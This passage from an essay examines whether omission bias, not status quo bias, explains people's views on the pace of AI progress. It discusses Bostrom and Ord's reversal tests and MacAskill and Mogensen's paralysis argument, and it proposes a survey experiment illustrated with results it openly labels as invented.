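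People can check their reasoning for omission bias by asking whether they give options lost through inaction the same weight as options lost through action. Suppose that a law limiting AI would close options worth 6, for instance by delaying new medicines, and that having no law would close options worth 10. Someone who only wants to keep valuable options open should support the law. Someone who counts losses from action double will compare 12 with 10 and oppose it, while sincerely believing that they are keeping options open.

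### Can the reversal tests detect omission bias?

In practice, the simple reversal test usually compares two actions with doing nothing, so a person with omission bias can easily reject both. Suppose that subsidies to speed AI up would do good worth 10 and harm worth 6, while a cap to slow it down would do good worth 6 and harm worth 10. The subsidies would be a net improvement of 4. But to someone who counts harm from action double, the subsidies seem to make things worse by 2 (10 − 12) and the cap by 14 (6 − 20). This person fails the test without being attached to the present pace. Their judgement is flawed, as the test suggests, but because of omission bias rather than status quo bias.

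Rewording the question largely solves the problem. Bostrom and Ord's test concerns a change to a parameter, whether or not anyone causes it, so one can ask whether it would be good if AI progress sped up or slowed down by itself. A dislike of acting can't explain why someone would regret both changes. Someone who would welcome one of them, but opposes every policy with the same effect, is not attached to the present pace. They may have omission bias, or good reason to fear that the policies would backfire.

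The double reversal test goes further because it changes what happens if people do nothing. A general preference for inaction cannot explain the usual answers, since almost nobody would let the first poisoning damage people's brains.

A milder omission bias might explain the preference. Suppose someone believes that an average intelligence of 100 is 10 units better than either 95 or 105. They accept the therapy, which does good worth 10 and no harm. Later they consider putting poison back to prevent a rise to 105. They estimate that this would do good worth 22 and harm worth 12, again a net gain of 10. But if they count harm from action double, they see a loss of 2 and refuse. Bostrom and Ord treat accepting the first intervention and declining to reverse it as a strong case for enhancement, but this person does both while believing that 100 is the best level.

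Bostrom and Ord are right that the moral difference between acting and allowing doesn't change the consequences. But the reversal test relies on people's judgements of the consequences, and omission bias can distort those judgements.

A small change to the story would help separate the explanations. Suppose the therapy wears off after a year and people have to take it again. When the poison disappears, doing nothing returns the average to 100, and people must act to reach 105. If they keep taking the therapy, omission bias cannot be the reason. If they let it lapse, but would not have poisoned the water in the original story, they may care more about avoiding action than about intelligence.

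The same change can be made to the stories about AI. In the original versions, somebody had to close the subsidised chip factories or lift the cap on computing power, so omission bias favoured keeping both. If the government instead had to renew the subsidy every year to keep the factories open, and renew the cap to keep it in force, omission bias would favour letting the factories close and the cap expire. A person whose answers depend on which version they hear is not really expressing a view about the best pace of AI progress.

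### Is it a bias to treat acts and omissions differently?

There are often good reasons to judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions. Ritov and Baron point out that people who cause harm by acting usually have worse intentions and put in more effort, whereas those who fail to prevent it may not have known about it. Also, when people know that others may not step in, they take more care of themselves, which is sometimes the most efficient way to prevent harm. But these reasons don't apply when someone knows the likely results of both acting and not acting.

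Many philosophers think the distinction matters even then. According to the doctrine of doing and allowing, the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing an equal harm. In a case devised by Philippa Foot, a driver is rushing to save five people from the incoming tide, and the only route is a narrow path with someone on it. Most people believe the driver must not run over one person to save five. If they are right, it is not always a mistake to prefer allowing a greater harm to doing a smaller one.

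Ritov and Baron respond with a case in which someone must choose between killing five people and letting ten die, all drawn at random from the same population. Killing the five halves everyone's risk of death, so everyone would want the decision-maker to do it. Vaccination is more like this case than Foot's, where the walker on the path gains nothing from the rescue.

AI policy falls somewhere between the two. Nobody knows who would die in a future AI disaster, so most people might accept a slowdown that reduced their own risk. But Bostrom's model suggests that the old and the sick have the most to lose from delay, and like the walker, they could complain that others are sacrificing them.

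Even if the doctrine is sound, it does little to support leaving AI alone. It applies most strongly to the companies, since they build the systems that might do harm. It also concerns what people may do, not which results are better, so it can't be used to answer the reversal test.

MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, raise a deeper problem for anyone who combines the doctrine with uncertainty about the distant future. Someone who drives to a supermarket slightly delays other drivers. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is then born and grows up to affect many other people. Over the centuries, the trip may cause hundreds or thousands of fatal accidents and prevent about as many.

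The driver has no reason to expect the trip to cause more deaths than it prevents, so someone who gave the two equal weight would be indifferent to these remote effects. But if causing a death counts twice as much as preventing one, a trip expected to cause 100 deaths and prevent 100 has a total of 100 − 200 = −100, which the benefits of shopping can't outweigh. Almost every other action has the same problem. People would therefore have to stay at home and do as little as possible, which is absurd. MacAskill and Mogensen conclude that something is wrong with the principles that imply this.

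Besides the doctrine of doing and allowing, the argument needs the principle that the reasons against harming people are stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. MacAskill and Mogensen reject the attempt to restore the balance by claiming that it is also better to save a life oneself than to let it be saved. In their example, you can use a single vial of medicine to save one person, or let somebody else use it to save five. Clearly you should let the five be saved, so doing good oneself has no such extra weight.

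One objection is that effects nobody could foresee don't matter morally. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that people can't defensibly ignore every risk below some fixed probability, because a chance small enough to ignore for one death may be far too large to ignore for a million. Another objection is that the driver does no harm if the harm comes about through other people's free choices. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that an arms trader who supplies a murderous dictator does harm, even though the dictator gives the orders.

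*Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, an essay on the EA Forum, objects that people ordinarily have a narrower idea of what it means to cause something. They may blame the arms trader, but not everyone in the supply chains that made a murder possible. This narrower idea seems a reasonable way to avoid paralysis, but it doesn't help an AI company much, because releasing a system with a known chance of causing a disaster is far closer to selling weapons than to buying milk.

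A defender of the doctrine could also say that the trip is acceptable because it is as likely to help each individual as to harm them. MacAskill and Mogensen don't find this convincing either. The defence allows people to risk causing harm when nobody expects to be worse off as a result, so anyone who uses it can no longer oppose an AI policy merely because it is an action with unforeseeable victims.

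MacAskill and Mogensen think the most promising response is to accept a very demanding duty to improve the long-term future. The good that people could do for the future would then outweigh the reasons for staying at home. A government that accepted this duty would choose an AI policy by its expected long-run effects and would give no special status to doing nothing.

The argument allows caution about specific dangers. If there is evidence that a new model could help someone make a pandemic virus, that harm is more likely than an equally large benefit. But unknown effects alone are not a reason to keep AI as it is, because they would equally be a reason to avoid everyday actions such as leaving the house.

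### An experiment on the pace of AI

An ordinary opinion poll cannot distinguish status quo bias from omission bias. People who say that AI should continue at its current pace may be attached to that pace, reluctant to see anybody intervene, or persuaded by an argument. The wording of the question can also change who has to act. People may read "Should AI companies slow down?" as a question about companies refraining from something, whereas "Should the government slow AI companies down?" is about the government taking action. Omission bias predicts more support for a slowdown with the first wording, though people might also answer differently because they distrust the government.

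None of the experiments on omission bias described above concerned AI, but Ritov and Baron's second experiment could be adapted to it. Participants would read about an imaginary country and choose whether AI there should improve threefold or tenfold a year. Everyone would read the same description of the benefits and dangers of each pace. The researchers would vary which pace was current and, separately, which pace would follow if the government did nothing. For the versions in which doing nothing changes the pace, they could tell participants that a law already in force will change it next year unless the government repeals the law.

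With invented results, the share of people choosing the slower pace might be:

| | Doing nothing leads to threefold | Doing nothing leads to tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Current pace is threefold | 60% | 45% |
| Current pace is tenfold | 55% | 40% |

Comparing the columns gives an omission bias of 15 percentage points, and comparing the rows gives a status quo bias of 5. If researchers included only the top left and bottom right groups, where inaction preserves the current pace, they would find a difference of 20 points but couldn't tell how much of it came from each bias. With about 350 participants, they would have an 80% chance of detecting the 15-point effect. They would need about 3,100 for the same chance of detecting the 5-point effect, so a small study could easily detect omission bias and miss status quo bias.

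The experiment could also test whether people are trying to keep their options open. Participants would get a third choice of putting off the decision for two years. Half would read that a reliable study of the dangers will be finished by then, and the other half that no such study is possible and nothing else will be learned in the meantime. Anyone who cares about option value should be much less willing to wait if they expect to learn nothing. If just as many people chose to wait in both groups, they would be behaving like the parents who held back because of a test that nobody could give their child.
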